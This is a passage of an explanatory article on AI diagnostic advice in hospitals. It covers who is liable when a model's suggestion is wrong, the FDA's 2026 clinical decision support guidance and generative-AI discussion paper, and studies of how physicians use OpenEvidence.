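Brodeur and colleagues argue, in Narang's summary, that using AI advice on patient care more might reduce the harm and expense of diagnostic errors, delays and lack of access to care, though people often see such advice as risky. The cardiologist Eric Topol (2026) adds that the medical community tends to play down its errors. If so, hospitals may be comparing AI with a doctor who makes fewer errors than real ones do.

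The argument is strongest where the alternative is no doctor at all. In Wu and colleagues' study of harmful advice, even the worst system was less likely to cause severe harm than doing nothing. The argument is weaker for a large teaching hospital in Boston, where every patient already sees several doctors. Trials also need not cause much delay. A hospital network can rarely install new software everywhere on the same day, so it can choose at random which wards get it first and use the others as the comparison group.

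### Who answers for a wrong suggestion

Rodman has said there is no formal framework for accountability yet. An injured patient can still sue, but courts have little precedent for dividing the blame when a language model contributed to the mistake.

Suppose the woman with sudden breathlessness comes to an emergency department that uses such a model. The model's list of possible diagnoses leaves out a lung clot, the doctor sends her home and she dies. The doctor, the hospital and the developer each had information that the others lacked. The doctor made the decision and could have thought of the clot without help. The hospital chose the software and may have set it up so that it never received her oxygen level. The developer may have known that the latest version missed more clots than the previous one.

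In the opposite case, the model lists the clot and the doctor dismisses it. The hospital then has a record of the ignored advice, which the family's lawyer can show to a jury. A doctor who expects this may order a scan after every warning. In the example with 50 wrong diagnoses, the 95 false alarms could then lead to 95 unnecessary tests.

Groups representing hospitals and doctors want the US Food and Drug Administration to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices that use generative AI. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports their argument that developers are best equipped to evaluate these devices. The groups have an obvious interest in this, but their argument is sound for faults in the model itself, since only the developer knows how it was trained and what changed in the last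 update. It is less convincing for faults in how a hospital uses the model, which the developer may never see.

Individual doctors also want clear rules on liability. In the American Medical Association's survey of 1,692 physicians, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), such rules were among the top priorities for regulation, as was monitoring AI tools after they reach the market.

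### What the FDA requires now

In the United States, the FDA regulates some software as a medical device. The law exempts certain programs that only support a clinician's decisions, and on 6 January 2026 the FDA issued new, nonbinding guidance on which ones qualify. According to the law firm Katten's summary, *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, software is probably exempt if it relies on ordinary clinical information, offers options instead of commands and shows its reasoning clearly enough for a clinician to evaluate. Software that interprets images, gives time-critical directions or does not show its logic will probably face oversight.

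*(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a summary by another law firm, Arnall Golden Gregory, says that a program that gives health professionals a differential diagnosis can qualify for the exemption. A hospital might therefore be able to use a model like o1 for second opinions on an ordinary ward without FDA review.

Emergency department decisions are often urgent, which could affect whether the model is regulated as a medical device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains the FDA's position that a clinician making a time-critical decision may not be able to review the basis for the software's advice independently. The agency has not defined "time-critical". A suspected lung clot at triage surely qualifies, while a list of diagnoses for a stable patient at admission may not. The same model could therefore be a regulated device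 at triage and exempt at admission. The stricter rules would make o1 harder to use where it had its clearest lead over the internists, but doctors also have the least time there to notice a mistake.

The background program would probably also need FDA review. The FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. But Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that this policy does not cover software that predicts the risk of a time-critical event. A warning that a patient may have an undiagnosed lung clot looks very much like such a prediction.

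It is also unclear whether reading a language model's explanation counts as reviewing the basis for its advice, because the explanation may not match the steps that produced the answer. The guidance doesn't help much here because, according to Covington, it doesn't cover AI.

The FDA has begun to consider rules specifically for generative AI. The discussion paper that FDA (2026) announced on 18 August asks for comments on how to assess such devices before and after they reach the market. One idea is to test their competence in a way "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed" (quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). This is close to Hopkins and Cornelisse's comparison with trainees and has the same weaknesses. A medical license assumes that the person who passed the test is the one who treats patients, but a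 model can be changed after it is tested.

The FDA discussion paper also proposes grading devices by how independently they act. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the scale runs from information that doesn't direct an action, to information that does, to supervised action, and then to fully autonomous action. A list of possible diagnoses would presumably be near the bottom, and a message telling a doctor to order a scan would be one step higher.

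None of this is in force. The paper consists largely of 26 questions, and FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that some of its ideas for monitoring devices after approval may require new legal powers. Some lawyers also doubt that the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The agency has received more than 500 comments, which give widely differing advice.

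### How clinicians already use AI

Many clinicians already use AI without waiting for trials or new rules. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) describes research on about 950,000 American physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who used the AI platform OpenEvidence. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Over that time, the clinicians sent it about 270 million questions, roughly 285 each.

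Diagnosis accounted for nearly 38 million questions, but that was only 13.9% of the total, and clinicians asked about treatment far more often. Most of the *Science* study's experiments tested diagnosis, and its one experiment on treatment had five cases, so the study provides little evidence about the most common use. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, see a similar problem across the field, where researchers mostly test these tools on hypothetical or exam-style questions. They built their own evaluation on 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties had sent to OpenEvidence.

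Between 35% and 88% of the questions fell outside the clinician's own field, depending on the specialty, with the highest share in emergency medicine. Anupam Jena, who led the research, concludes that doctors often use AI where they lack specific expertise. That is worrying because they are less likely to spot a wrong answer. But the figure for emergency medicine probably exaggerates the problem. Emergency physicians treat heart attacks, broken bones and poisonings every day, and a question about a heart drug may count as cardiology even if it concerns their routine work.

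The study measured use and did not check whether the answers were right or helped patients. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, as Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) points out. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article for Swiss doctors, adds that the publisher of JAMA, where the study appeared, licenses content to the platform. These interests are a reason to treat any claim about quality carefully, but they probably did not distort a count of users.

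In the AMA's survey, 17% of physicians reported using AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024, while 39% used it to summarize research and standards of care. The survey's main figure, that 81% of physicians use AI at work, is a little too high because it includes 9% who were unsure which applications their practice offered. In the AMA's breakdown, 72% used at least one application.

If a hospital delays deciding whether to adopt a model, its staff may start using one anyway. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (2026) observes that doctors often bypass the hospital IT departments that would normally approve new software. An approved tool would at least let the hospital record what the model suggested and what the doctor did next. Doctors also need training. *Hospitalists Are Already Using AI* argues that access achieves little without it and a plan for where the model fits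 into doctors' work.

Training matters most for young doctors, since physicians within ten years of graduation used OpenEvidence more than any other group relative to their numbers. An editorial published with the JAMA study discusses whether ready-made summaries strengthen their learning or replace the effort that builds clinical judgment. Nonalgorithmic suggests testing residents without the tool at the start and end of their training, and recording how often they check its answers against a source. Residents who can no longer diagnose a condition such as a lung clot unaided would be less able to catch a model's mistakes.
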